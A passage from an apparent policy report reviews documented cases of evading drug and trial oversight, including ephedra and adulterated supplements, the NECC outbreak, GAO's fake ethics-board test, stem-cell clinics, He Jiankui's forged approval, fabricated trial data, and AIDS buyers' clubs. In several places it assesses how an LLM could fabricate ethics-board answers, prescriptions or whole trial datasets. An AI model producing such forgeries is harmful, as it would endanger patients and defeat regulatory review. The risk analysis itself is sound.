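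### Drugs inside dietary supplements

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 made something like Krebs's strategy lawful for a large class of products. It classified vitamins, herbs and similar products as food, so makers can sell them without first showing that they are safe or effective. To remove an ingredient already on sale, the FDA has to show that it is too risky.

The FDA took years to ban supplements containing ephedra, a herb whose stimulant, ephedrine, raises blood pressure. Companies sold them for weight loss and athletic performance. In 1997 the FDA proposed limiting the dose, but it withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after critics attacked the evidence. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the agency that it knew of no serious reactions among its customers, but in 2002 it handed over more than 13,000 complaints. The following year Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old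 baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking an ephedra product. The FDA banned the supplements in 2004, after receiving reports of about 155 deaths. Those reports do not prove that ephedra caused the deaths, but the companies did not have to run trials that could have settled the question.

The ban seems to have largely worked for ephedrine itself. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (Tucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten years of FDA warnings about supplements containing drugs. Of 317 weight-loss products, two contained ephedrine, while 269 contained sibutramine, a prescription weight-loss drug that left the US market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. This may be substitution, where sellers move to another product when one is blocked, but the data cannot show whether the same sellers switched.

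The study found 776 cases of adulterated products between 2007 and 2016. Most were for sexual enhancement or weight loss, and in nearly 98% of cases the label did not mention the drug. Selling such a product is illegal under any reading of the 1994 Act, so these cases count as evasion. Sellers benefit from the Act only because nobody examines a supplement before it goes on sale.

Companies recalled fewer than half of the products, 360 out of 776. For another 342, the FDA only published a notice telling people not to buy them. Such notices became more common over time and made up more than 80% of warnings in 2015 and 2016. One reason may be that the FDA often could not say who was responsible. From 2012 to 2016 it named no company for 69% of the products, many of which its staff had bought online or found in international mail. Some sellers carried on after a warning. The FDA caught 28 products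 more than once, and 19 of those contained a new drug the second or third time.

Muscle-building supplements may be an exception. A single recall in 2009 covered 66 of them, and the FDA reported very few others after 2010. Sellers may have stopped adding steroids, or the agency may have focused on other products.

The FDA's count of 776 adulterated products marketed as supplements over a 10-year period does not show how common adulteration is. The agency cannot test every product, so the count includes only those it caught, and it concentrates on the kinds of product it already suspects. An industry representative quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Paper says 776 products marketed as supplements over 10-year period* (2018) argued that the problem is small, comparing the 776 with the 50,000 or more supplements on the market, and that buyers can easily avoid products with "outrageous names".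 That comparison gives a rate of about 1.6%, or under 1% using the estimate of 85,000 supplements in Science News' *Hundreds of dietary supplements are tainted with potentially harmful drugs*. The count has kept rising. According to *Adulteration of Brain Health (Cognitive, Mood, and Sleep Enhancement) Food Supplements*, a broader FDA database of health fraud listed 1,967 products by the end of 2023.

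The representative's point about names also leaves out the men most at risk. Sildenafil, the ingredient in Viagra, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in men who take nitrates for heart disease. Doctors tell them not to take it, which gives them more reason than most to try a "natural" alternative. Sildenafil was in 47% of the adulterated sexual-enhancement products. Nobody has measured how many people such products injure. Tucker and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States, but it covers all supplements, including ordinary vitamins.

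### A drug factory with a pharmacy licence

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Framingham, Massachusetts, held a licence as a compounding pharmacy. It made injections in large batches, rather than for individual prescriptions, and shipped them to hospitals and clinics around the country. It had neither FDA approval for these drugs nor the controls that a manufacturer needs to keep them sterile.

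In September 2012 a doctor in Tennessee reported a patient with fungal meningitis, a rare infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The patient had recently received a steroid injection for back pain. State officials soon found more cases and traced them to NECC. The company had sent out three contaminated batches, about 17,700 vials, and nearly 14,000 people in 23 states had received injections from them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections, roughly one for every 20 people exposed, and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors later put the death toll at more than 100.

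Regulators had known about NECC for a decade. The FDA inspected it in 2002 after patients reacted badly to its injections. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had advised Massachusetts in 2003 to stop the company from manufacturing until it could show that it made its products reliably. The state settled with NECC in 2006 without closing it. The FDA sent a warning letter the same year and took no further action before the outbreak. Each authority could see the company as partly the other's responsibility. The law was also unclear, because the Supreme Court had struck down the advertising restrictions in the federal compounding law in 2002, and appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest still applied.

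Prosecutors charged 14 people in 2014, saying that staff had used expired ingredients and ignored mould in the rooms where they prepared the drugs. The company had invented patients, with names such as Michael Jackson and Diana Ross, to make bulk orders look like prescriptions. Juries convicted Barry Cadden, the owner and head pharmacist, and Glenn Chin, who supervised the clean rooms, of racketeering and fraud, but not of murder. After appeals, Cadden's sentence was 14 and a half years and Chin's was 10 and a half. In 2024 both men pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter in Michigan, where 11 of the patients in the case had died.

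Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. The act removed section 503A's advertising restrictions, so that the rest of the section clearly applied nationwide. It also created section 503B for outsourcing facilities, which register with the FDA, follow manufacturing standards, accept inspections and report serious side effects. No compounding outbreak of this size has occurred since, but such outbreaks were also rare before 2012.

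The Act gave honest bulk compounders a lawful category, but registration is voluntary. A company that tells its state board it fills individual prescriptions, as NECC did, can still go unnoticed by the FDA until somebody checks. In recent years, sellers of compounded weight-loss injections have used the same gap on a far larger scale.

### What the sellers needed

Scientific knowledge was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Merrell licensed a drug that a German company already made and sold. Laetrile came from crushed apricot pits, and two factories in Tijuana produced it. The pharmacists at NECC were trained to make sterile drugs but neglected to do so. Only some supplement sellers used ingredients that took much chemistry to make. In the early years of the study by Tucker and colleagues, most sexual-enhancement products contained chemical relatives of sildenafil rather than sildenafil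 itself. Sildenafil became more common from 2012, and the researchers think this may be because its patent expired outside the United States, which made it easier to buy, so these sellers apparently used whatever drug was available.

In these cases, the gatekeepers and the patients lacked knowledge. More than 1,000 doctors had thalidomide without Kelsey knowing about them, and their patients often did not know the pills were experimental. Clinics that bought NECC's steroid could not see the mould in it.

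All the sellers had a willing supplier, somebody's trust, and a legal category that kept the FDA from reviewing the drug before people took it. Patients took thalidomide because their own doctor gave it to them, and clinics bought from NECC because it was a licensed pharmacy. AI cannot issue a licence or make a drug, but it could help write the sales manuals, testimonials and false prescriptions. NECC's false prescriptions, though, went unchallenged for years under the names of pop stars, so better forgeries would have made little difference unless somebody had been checking them.

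AI could matter more by increasing the number of sellers. Merrell and NECC were single companies at known addresses, and new laws dealt fairly well with the routes they had used. The sellers of adulterated supplements are numerous and often anonymous, and two decades of warnings have not stopped them. If AI lets many more people run such a business, future cases will probably look more like the supplement market than like thalidomide.

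But these cases are a biased sample, because people record disasters and seldom notice evasion that does little visible harm. Doctors traced thalidomide and NECC's steroid because both caused conditions so rare that a handful of cases stood out. Sibutramine's harm is much harder to detect. The trial that led to its withdrawal followed about 10,000 people at high risk, and 11.4% of those taking it had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 10.0% of those taking a placebo. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack after taking a "herbal" slimming pill has no reason to suspect the pill. Evasion that helped people is at least as likely to go unrecorded, so these cases cannot show how often going around the FDA does harm.

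The documented cases also include only people who succeeded. Someone who wanted to sell an unapproved drug in 1975 but could not work out how to make it or where to find customers does not appear in FDA or court records. The number of such people is unknown, and they are the people AI would help most.

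## Documented cases: clinics and researchers who avoided trial oversight

Ethics boards work mostly from documents, so in 2008 investigators working for the US Congress began testing how far they could get with false documents alone.

### A study of a device that did not exist

The investigators worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a House subcommittee that they had invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a false CV and medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They wrote the protocol from information on the internet and left parts of it vague. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they modelled the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They then sent the protocol to three independent ethics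 boards, which are private and separate from the organizations whose research they review.

One board approved the study unanimously after asking for a simpler consent form, and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device, but nobody at the board checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it.

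The other two boards were much more careful. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". One board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other asked for the diagram that the surgeon would use to record incisions. The investigators withdrew both applications because they lacked the expertise to invent the answers. But none of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

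GAO also set up a fake ethics board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!". The Department of Health and Human Services listed the board in its online directory. A real company then asked the board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies made inquiries. The department had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations a month, along with 300 applications from research organizations, and did not check whether the information submitted was true.

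Three boards are too few to estimate how common careless review is, and GAO chose ones that asked for little paperwork at the start. The two refusals are more informative about AI than the approval, because the investigators failed there when they could not answer technical questions, and an LLM can now draft plausible answers to such questions. An LLM could not have supplied real animal results, but the board that requested them asked only for a copy, which an LLM could have fabricated.

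Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, advertised a 48-hour turnaround and offered a coupon for a free first review, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*. The FDA sent it a warning letter in April 2009. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009) reports that Coast decided to close later that month and had to find other boards for about 300 active trials.

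### Board shopping

A researcher who takes a rejected study to another board without mentioning the rejection is "board shopping". In 1998 the health department's inspector general had heard of "a few situations" in which this had happened, and recommended that researchers disclose earlier reviews. The inspector general had no objection to a second opinion but wanted the second board to know what had worried the first. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the FDA asked the public how common the practice was and whether a rule was necessary.

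The FDA received 55 comments, most from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and did not think it was a significant problem. Many also worried that a rule would give boards more work and make studies start later. The FDA dropped the idea in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), concluding that board shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

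The evidence for that conclusion was weak. A board usually can't tell that a study it receives was rejected elsewhere, so its members would know little first-hand about how common board shopping was. Researchers who had done it had no reason to tell the FDA.

Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), while mergers reduced the number of these boards. Having fewer boards makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, but each careless board then affects more trials. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year across about 2,300 US boards, or roughly one per board every 17 years. The health department's research-protection office aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

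The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Neither agency has measured how well boards protect participants. GAO suggested several ways to do so, including mock protocols, which it had used in its own test.

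### Stem-cell clinics

Some clinics avoid ethics boards by presenting an experiment as ordinary treatment. Stem-cell clinics typically take cells from a patient's fat or bone marrow, or buy products made from donated birth tissue, and inject them. Most advertise pain relief, but some claim to treat conditions such as Alzheimer's disease or autism.

Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, counted US businesses that advertised stem cell treatments online without FDA approval or convincing evidence. A 2016 search had found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. By March 2021 there were 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. Better search methods explain part of the increase, but Turner also found many announcements of new openings. Only 56 businesses listed their prices, and the median was $4,000.

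Much of this growth came while the FDA was deliberately enforcing its rules selectively, to give businesses time to find out whether they needed approval and apply for it, though few reportedly did. The agency sued some clinics, issued 14 warning letters and wrote to another 400 businesses, but many companies seem to have used the period to start selling. Most of the companies in Turner's study were still selling after that period ended.

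The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions* (2021) describes life-threatening infections, chronic pain and deaths among patients. The number of injuries is unknown, because clinics have little reason to report them. Many patients choose a clinic based on other patients' stories. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* examined 59 businesses and found testimonials on 42 of their websites, while only four mentioned a registered clinical trial.

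A registered trial can also mislead patients. In 2015 three women with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision, found a Florida clinic through ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of studies. Each paid $5,000, and staff injected cells from her own fat into both her eyes on the same day. Within days the women could make out little more than fingers or a moving hand, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Unapproved stem cell treatment blinds 3*. Kuriyan and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017 that a year after the injections the women's vision ranged from 20/200, the US threshold for legal blindness, to no perception of light.

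The women believed they were taking part in the trial listed on the registry. But the sponsor withdrew that trial before enrolling anyone and had never filed an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Review of Ophthalmology's *Physicians Warn of the Perils of Stem Cell Therapy* adds that the clinic's written information did not mention a trial or an ethics board. A competent board would probably have objected to treating both eyes at once, since staff could have learned from the first eye before risking the second.

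The trial's sponsor, Bioheart, later became U.S. Stem Cell. In 2019 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the company and its clinic had sold an adulterated and misbranded drug, as Science 2.0's *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug* (2019) reports. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled the other way on a similar treatment at other clinics, which argued that they were performing surgery because they took cells out of a patient and put them back. An appeals court unanimously reversed the California ruling (Gonzalez, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA's Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal in October 2025. In The Niche's *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025), the Stanford law professor Hank Greely points out that the refusal was not a decision on the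 merits, so the question could return in another case.

While the FDA was winning in court, several states were loosening restrictions on stem-cell treatments. The Florida Senate's *Stem cell therapy* (2025) sets out a law that lets doctors use stem-cell products without FDA approval for orthopaedics, wound care and pain. The cells must come from an accredited facility that is registered with the FDA. Doctors must obtain signed consent and state in their advertisements that the FDA has not approved the treatment. These rules help protect patients from contamination and deception, but doctors do not have to show that the treatment works. About 85% of the businesses in Turner's study claimed to treat pain, so Florida has legalized much of what such clinics usually sell.

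Wyoming became the fourth state with such a law in March 2026, after Nevada, Utah and Florida, according to *'Right to Try' Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026), an article on a company's website. The Niche's *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026) predicted that Wyoming's law would hurt people. Federal law still applies in all four states, so a doctor who follows state law can still break federal law. The FDA also continues to enforce its rules. In August 2026 it sent an Arizona company a warning letter over unapproved products, according to the FDA's *R3 Medical Companies* (2026).

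### The herpes vaccine tested on St Kitts

William Halford, an immunologist at Southern Illinois University, had developed a weakened live herpes virus that he hoped would treat people who already had herpes. In 2016 about 20 volunteers, mostly Americans, travelled to the Caribbean island of St Kitts, where he gave them a series of injections. Halford and his company, Rational Vaccines, had not applied to the FDA or obtained approval from an ethics board. Kaiser Health News revealed the trial in August 2017, two months after Halford died of cancer. Officials in St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had told them about it.

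Kaiser Health News later reported that Halford had also injected people in hotel rooms in Illinois in 2013. The university at first said it was not responsible for the St Kitts trial because an independent company had run it, but later acknowledged serious violations of the rules.

Halford reported that the vaccine had reduced participants' outbreaks. Some participants agreed, but three sued the company, saying the injections had harmed them. The trial had no control group, so its results cannot show whether the vaccine worked. Herpes outbreaks often become less frequent over time without treatment, so some participants would probably have improved anyway. An ethics board would have asked who would care for participants if something went wrong, which was important because the lead investigator was seriously ill and the participants lived in another country.

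A group of investors that included the billionaire Peter Thiel funded the company after the trial, even though the trial had lacked approval. Halford did not need false documents, because he chose a place where nobody was checking and volunteers who trusted him. His ability to make the virus and his access to a laboratory were hard to replace.

### He Jiankui's forged approval

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

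He Jiankui had produced a document showing approval from a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee. The hospital said it suspected the signatures were forged and that the committee had never met to discuss the project. Provincial investigators later concluded that He had forged the ethics papers. They found that he had recruited eight couples in which the father had HIV. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so he had other people take the fathers' blood tests.

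The experiment had little medical justification, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. Editing can cause unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, which the girls could pass on to their own children. He Jiankui has said that the children are healthy, but he has not published data that would let other scientists check.

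In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. A phone call to the hospital's ethics committee would have exposed the forged approval. But the forgery was a small part of the work, which also took skilled embryologists, a fertility clinic and willing couples. Several scientists in the United States also knew of the plan. Some advised him against it, but none made it public in time to stop it.

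China has since introduced tighter rules for new biomedical techniques. Researchers must register stem-cell studies and get approval before offering the results as treatment, according to Legal Daily's *干细胞治疗必须由具备资质的专业医疗机构开展* (2026). In July 2026 the National Health Commission warned that some people were still promoting stem-cell "anti-ageing injections" and giving infusions without permission. It reminded the public that beauty salons may not provide medical treatment and that nobody may charge for experimental stem-cell products.

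### Trials with invented data

Other researchers have avoided the difficulties of a trial by making up some or all of the results. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He looked for signs of false data, such as impossible values and blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. In 2021, he reported finding false data in 73 of the trials, or 14%. He considered 43 of them so unreliable that he called them "zombie" trials.

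Carlisle found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only 2% of the 373 for which he had just the manuscript. This gap exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped, because he at first asked for them mainly when a trial looked suspicious, and later from all authors in certain countries. He also relied on his own judgment, and some of the errors may have been innocent. Even so, most journal reviewers see only the manuscript, so they probably miss a great deal of false data.

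Invented results can reach patients through treatment guidelines. In the 2000s a Dutch group led by the cardiologist Don Poldermans published trials suggesting that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, protected patients during surgery. Poldermans also chaired the committee that wrote the European guideline recommending them. In 2011 an inquiry at his hospital in Rotterdam found that he had used fictitious data and failed to obtain proper consent. He apologized but denied intending to deceive. After the guideline had recommended beta-blockers for years, Bouri and colleagues pooled the remaining trials and found that patients who started the drugs before surgery were 27% more likely to die than those on placebo. Most of that result came from one large trial that used a high dose, so a gentler regimen may be safer.

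Ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, followed a similar course during the COVID-19 pandemic. An Egyptian study posted online in 2020 reported that it greatly reduced deaths. Jack Lawrence, a British student, found that the data included blocks of repeated patient records and people who had died before the study began. The website withdrew the study in July 2021. An influential review that included the study had found that ivermectin roughly halved deaths, but the benefit disappeared when the reviewers excluded suspect trials. By then many people had taken the drug, some in versions made for animals.

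Doctors could prescribe both beta-blockers and ivermectin off-label, so the only check on their use was the prescriber, who relied on published evidence. Inventing a trial takes no laboratory or patients. An LLM can write both the paper and the spreadsheet behind it, and researchers have tested this.

### Lawful testing offshore and in special zones

A company can also lawfully choose a country with lighter rules. In Australia, for example, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator, which does not review the data first. This is avoidance from an American point of view, but the trial still gets an ethics review, and the FDA can accept the results if the trial meets the agency's standards.

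Businesses in Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, can choose the regulations of one of several developed countries or propose their own, and must carry insurance. Minicircle, a US company, used the zone to offer an experimental gene therapy intended to build muscle and slow ageing, reportedly for about $25,000. Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera kept operating while it pursued a claim of more than $10 billion against the government.

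Montana has brought part of this approach into the United States. In 2023 it widened access to experimental drugs beyond people with life-threatening illnesses. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill to license clinics that offer such drugs. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that the bill failed a vote in the House before members revived it and passed it by one vote.

The final rules came out in July 2026. Each clinic must have a review board, which the state's health department defines as a body that evaluates patient safety and treatment results (Montana DPHHS, 2026). According to *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, the first board has formed and charges $12,500 to review a treatment. Most treatments will have completed a Phase 1 trial, though the law also allows equivalent documentation. Patients must have "evaluated" the approved alternatives but don't need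 to have tried them.

Supporters argue that people already go abroad for experimental treatments, and that a licensed clinic at home would be safer. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* quotes Dylan Livingston, who heads a group that promotes longevity research, as saying he would "rather be in Montana than Honduras" for a gene therapy. Supporters also believe adults should be free to take such risks, particularly when they may die before a trial ends. Clinics could also collect information that would otherwise be lost. According to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, the draft rules required clinics to record each patient's side effects and response to treatment.

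This argument is reasonable for people who would otherwise go to an unlicensed clinic abroad. It is much weaker for those who would have stayed at home, and a clinic in Montana will probably attract many of them. Norstella's figures imply that about one in seven programmes that pass Phase 1 eventually wins approval. Clinic records will not reliably show which treatments work, because there is no control group and patients who pay may differ from those who don't.

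The review boards also earn fees from the developers whose treatments they assess, as Coast IRB did. The rules forbid conflicts of interest between board members and the clinics they review, but a board that often rejects treatments may still lose business. Developers also face a federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. A state can license a clinic but cannot lift that ban, as with Laetrile in the 1970s.

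### What documents could and could not do

These cases differ greatly in how much of the work consisted of producing text.

| Case | What documents achieved | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's test | Approval by an ethics board and official registration | Nothing, because GAO treated nobody |
| Florida eye injections | A registry entry that patients trusted | Liposuction, cell processing and injections |
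| St Kitts vaccine | Very little | A laboratory-made virus and volunteers |
| He Jiankui | Apparent ethics approval | Embryo editing, a fertility clinic, eight couples and stand-ins for blood tests |
| Invented trials | Publication and influence on guidelines | A researcher whom journals would trust |

AI could therefore make the most difference to invented trials, which exist only as documents. It would have helped Halford or He much less, since they already had the scientific knowledge and needed laboratories and volunteers. Stem-cell clinics fall in between. A doctor who already owns the equipment could use an LLM to write the consent forms, registry entries and advertisements, but would still have to treat each patient in person.

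Asking for more documents gives less protection as documents get easier to produce. In several of these cases, a board could have exposed the fraud by looking beyond the applicant's papers, such as by searching the FDA's database or telephoning the hospital that had supposedly approved a study. Visiting research sites also provides a check beyond the paperwork, but many boards do not do it routinely. Of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed for its 2023 report, only two did. Officials at two others said they expected the companies sponsoring the trials to oversee the sites and report any violations.

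## Documented cases: patients who obtained or made their own treatment

Some patients bypassed gatekeepers to get a drug or device for their own use, either because none had been approved yet or because they could not afford the one that existed.

### AIDS buyers' clubs

The FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, in 1987. By then AIDS patients were setting up buyers' clubs, which pooled members' money to import drugs that were hard to get in the United States. One club, the Healing Alternatives Foundation in San Francisco, belonged to a nationwide network, according to LSE's *Citizens against AIDS and the FDA* (2021).

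Some of the drugs were useful. Fluconazole, for example, treats a deadly form of meningitis common in people with AIDS, and doctors in several European countries could already prescribe it when activists arranged to import it (Los Angeles Times' *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*). Patients who could pay about $800 a month got it before the FDA approved it in 1990.

Dextran, one of the clubs' most popular products, was almost certainly useless. Japanese pharmacies had long sold it for clogged arteries, and in a test tube it stopped HIV from infecting cells. But when researchers gave it by mouth to six healthy volunteers, they found no sign that it had reached the bloodstream. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, knew of the results for more than a month before he confirmed them to a reporter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular Drug for AIDS Seen as Ineffective*.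 Thousands of people were probably taking dextran at the time. Young said the results were preliminary and he had not wanted to dash patients' hopes.

The clubs also sold copies of ddC, an antiviral drug that Hoffmann-La Roche was still testing. Between 8,000 and 10,000 patients had used the copies by February 1992, according to The Pharma Letter's *US FDA BANS COPIED ZALCITABINE* (1992). FDA tests found that some samples contained no drug and others twice the labelled amount. Too much ddC can cause painful nerve damage. The FDA asked the clubs to stop selling the capsules, which they did, and let the clubs stay open. Sally Cooper, who ran a New York club, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the club tested its products extensively and that doctors referred most of its customers.

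Many members took ddC together with AZT. In the memoir *Day Of The Hivid*, the AIDS activist Chan recalls telling a Roche employee that the clubs' experience had already shown the combination to be better than AZT alone. The employee replied that the company's scientists wanted proof. *TAG at 20*, by Treatment Action Group, describes a trial that then found no advantage in people for whom AZT had stopped working. In 1995 a larger trial, Delta, found that the combination prolonged life in people who had not taken AZT before. The activists were right about some patients, but they could not have told which ones from the clubs' experience.

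The clubs lost much of their business once effective drugs reached pharmacies. Onstott (1997) reported in *Not Dead Yet* that sales had fallen as patients switched to combinations containing the new protease inhibitors.

### The underground trial of Compound Q

Compound Q was trichosanthin, a protein from a Chinese plant. Doctors in China used it to induce abortions. In April 1989 researchers in San Francisco announced that it killed HIV-infected cells in a test tube. People were soon "injecting themselves in their kitchens", according to a doctor quoted in Time's *Guerrilla Drug Trials*. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, an activist group, thought a secret trial would be safer.

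The organizers took some of the precautions a regulator would have wanted. They had the US manufacturer, Genelabs, check that the imported drug matched its own, without telling the company why, and they filmed each patient giving consent. But no ethics board reviewed the plan, and the organizers skipped the usual first stage, in which doctors start with a tiny dose and raise it slowly. An official trial at San Francisco General Hospital was at that stage, and some of Delaney's volunteers received 17 times as much of the drug as the patients there.

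Frontline's *The Trial of Compound Q*, the transcript of a 1990 television programme, follows the first three volunteers. A week after the first infusion, their white blood cell counts had at least doubled. After the second, Tandy Belew became severely confused and another volunteer developed a high fever. Alan Levin, the doctor in charge, wanted to stop. Delaney pointed out that the blood tests showed no harm and suggested letting the next patients decide for themselves. "I just see the evidence of harm walking through the door," Levin replied. The trial went on with healthier patients.

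In late June the press learned that a volunteer had fallen into a coma and died soon after his first dose. By September, two more of the 51 participants had died. The deaths alone are weak evidence of harm, because most of these men were already very ill. If a third of such patients died each year, about six of the 51 would have died in four months without the drug. The reactions in the brain are stronger evidence, since they came within days of treatment. The trial's published results list dementia or coma in two patients, according to *A Sixty-Year Research and Development of Trichosanthin, a Ribosome-Inactivating Protein*.

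Compound Q would still have been dangerous under official oversight. One patient in the hospital's trial also had a severe neurological reaction. Discover's *The Cure that Killed* describes an approved trial of a hepatitis B drug at the National Institutes of Health in which five volunteers died. But starting with low doses would probably have revealed Compound Q's effects on the brain with less harm to the patients.

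The FDA wrote to Delaney in August that the trial was illegal and that he should stop. It ended the letter by saying that it looked forward to working with him, and it later approved a community trial of the drug with Project Inform.

Project Inform reported that a marker of HIV in the blood had fallen by half in nine of 15 patients (Pink Sheet's *COMPOUND Q FOR AIDS*). Genelabs later ran a randomized trial of Compound Q in 148 patients, and BioWorld reported that the drug had not slowed the disease by a statistically significant amount. The drug never came into general use. Belew, who had recovered after stopping all his medicines, went back on Compound Q that December and believed it was working.

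The underground trial did have some value. Doctors monitored people who would otherwise have injected the drug at home, and within four months Delaney could tell a crowd of 500 that the drug was not a cure.

### The reforms AIDS activists won

*Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* (Matthews and Iltis, 2015) lists the main changes in FDA policy. In 1987 the FDA set out formal ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials. In 1988 it introduced faster approval for drugs against conditions such as AIDS. That year it also began letting patients import small amounts of unapproved medicines, after buyers' clubs complained that dextran was hard to get. A "parallel track" for HIV patients who could not join a trial followed in 1990. In 1992 the agency began to approve some drugs based on early signs, such as blood test results, before companies had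 shown that patients lived longer.

Protests probably did more to bring about these reforms than Compound Q did. The first two reforms came before the underground trial, and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS researcher, had proposed the parallel track before the trial became news. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits activists' confrontations with officials for speeding up approvals by two years or more. *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* quotes Fauci's later view that the old, rigid approach to trials was "ill-suited" to HIV.

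Wider access also made the drugs harder to study. Matthews and Iltis note that fewer patients joined trials, and that the trials took longer and were often less rigorous. They still think the compromise was better than what came before, when trial participants secretly took other drugs and shared their pills.

The other example turned out much worse. In the 1990s, women with advanced breast cancer sued to make insurers pay for very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. This was early access to an unproven treatment rather than circumvention, because the drugs were already on the market for other uses. Many women did not want to risk being in a trial's control group, so the trials took years to finish. They eventually showed that the treatment did not help women live longer, and some women died sooner because of it.

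### Hepatitis C buyers' clubs

By 2014 new drugs could cure most hepatitis C infections in about three months, but one of them, Sovaldi, had a list price of $84,000. Some Asian factories sold generic versions at about 1% of the brand's price, according to *Comparative Antiviral Efficacy of Generic Sofosbuvir versus Brand Name Sofosbuvir with Ribavirin*. James Freeman, a family doctor in Tasmania, helped set up FixHepC, a buyers' club that advised patients on importing the generics. Australia and the United Kingdom allow people to import medicines for their own use, so this was avoidance rather than evasion.

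In 2017, Freeman presented results for 448 patients, according to aidsmap's *Generic hepatitis C drugs continue to produce high cure rates*. Twelve weeks after treatment ended, 90% had no detectable virus, which doctors count as a cure. Three other groups of patients who had obtained generics reported cures in 222 of 229 people, or 97%. The usual cure rate is 90% to 95%. Patients who did badly may have been less likely to send in their results, although Freeman lost track of only two of the 448.

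Evidence from ordinary clinics supports these figures. *Effectiveness of generic direct-acting agents for the treatment of hepatitis C* (Perazzo, Castro and colleagues, 2019) combined 19 studies covering 57,433 people and found cure rates of 96% to 98%. The four studies that compared generics with brand-name drugs found no difference.

Some patients apparently had the right drugs but not enough of them. Only 82% of patients with genotype 3, one strain of the virus, were free of it after twelve weeks, and Freeman blamed many of the relapses on under-treatment.

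### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes need injected insulin. Too much can make their blood sugar fall low enough to kill them, while too little slowly damages their organs. In 2014 Dana Lewis, who has the disease, feared dying in her sleep because she kept sleeping through her glucose monitor's alarm. Van Nostrand, in *We’re All One Crisis Away From Taking Unlicensed Research Peptides*, describes how Lewis, her partner Scott Leibrand and other volunteers wrote software that read the monitor and adjusted an insulin pump. They designed it to err toward too little insulin and kept the pump's built-in limits.

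In 2015 they made the code public, and thousands of people have since built such systems. The FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016, a year or two after the earliest users began using theirs. In 2019 the agency warned against unapproved systems after one user had an insulin overdose.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another community system. The share of the day their blood sugar was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and people who build their own medical device are probably unusually careful.

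Stronger evidence came from the first randomized trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). It assigned 44 patients to a community-designed system and 53 to a glucose sensor and an ordinary pump. After 24 weeks, patients using the community-designed system spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 55% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

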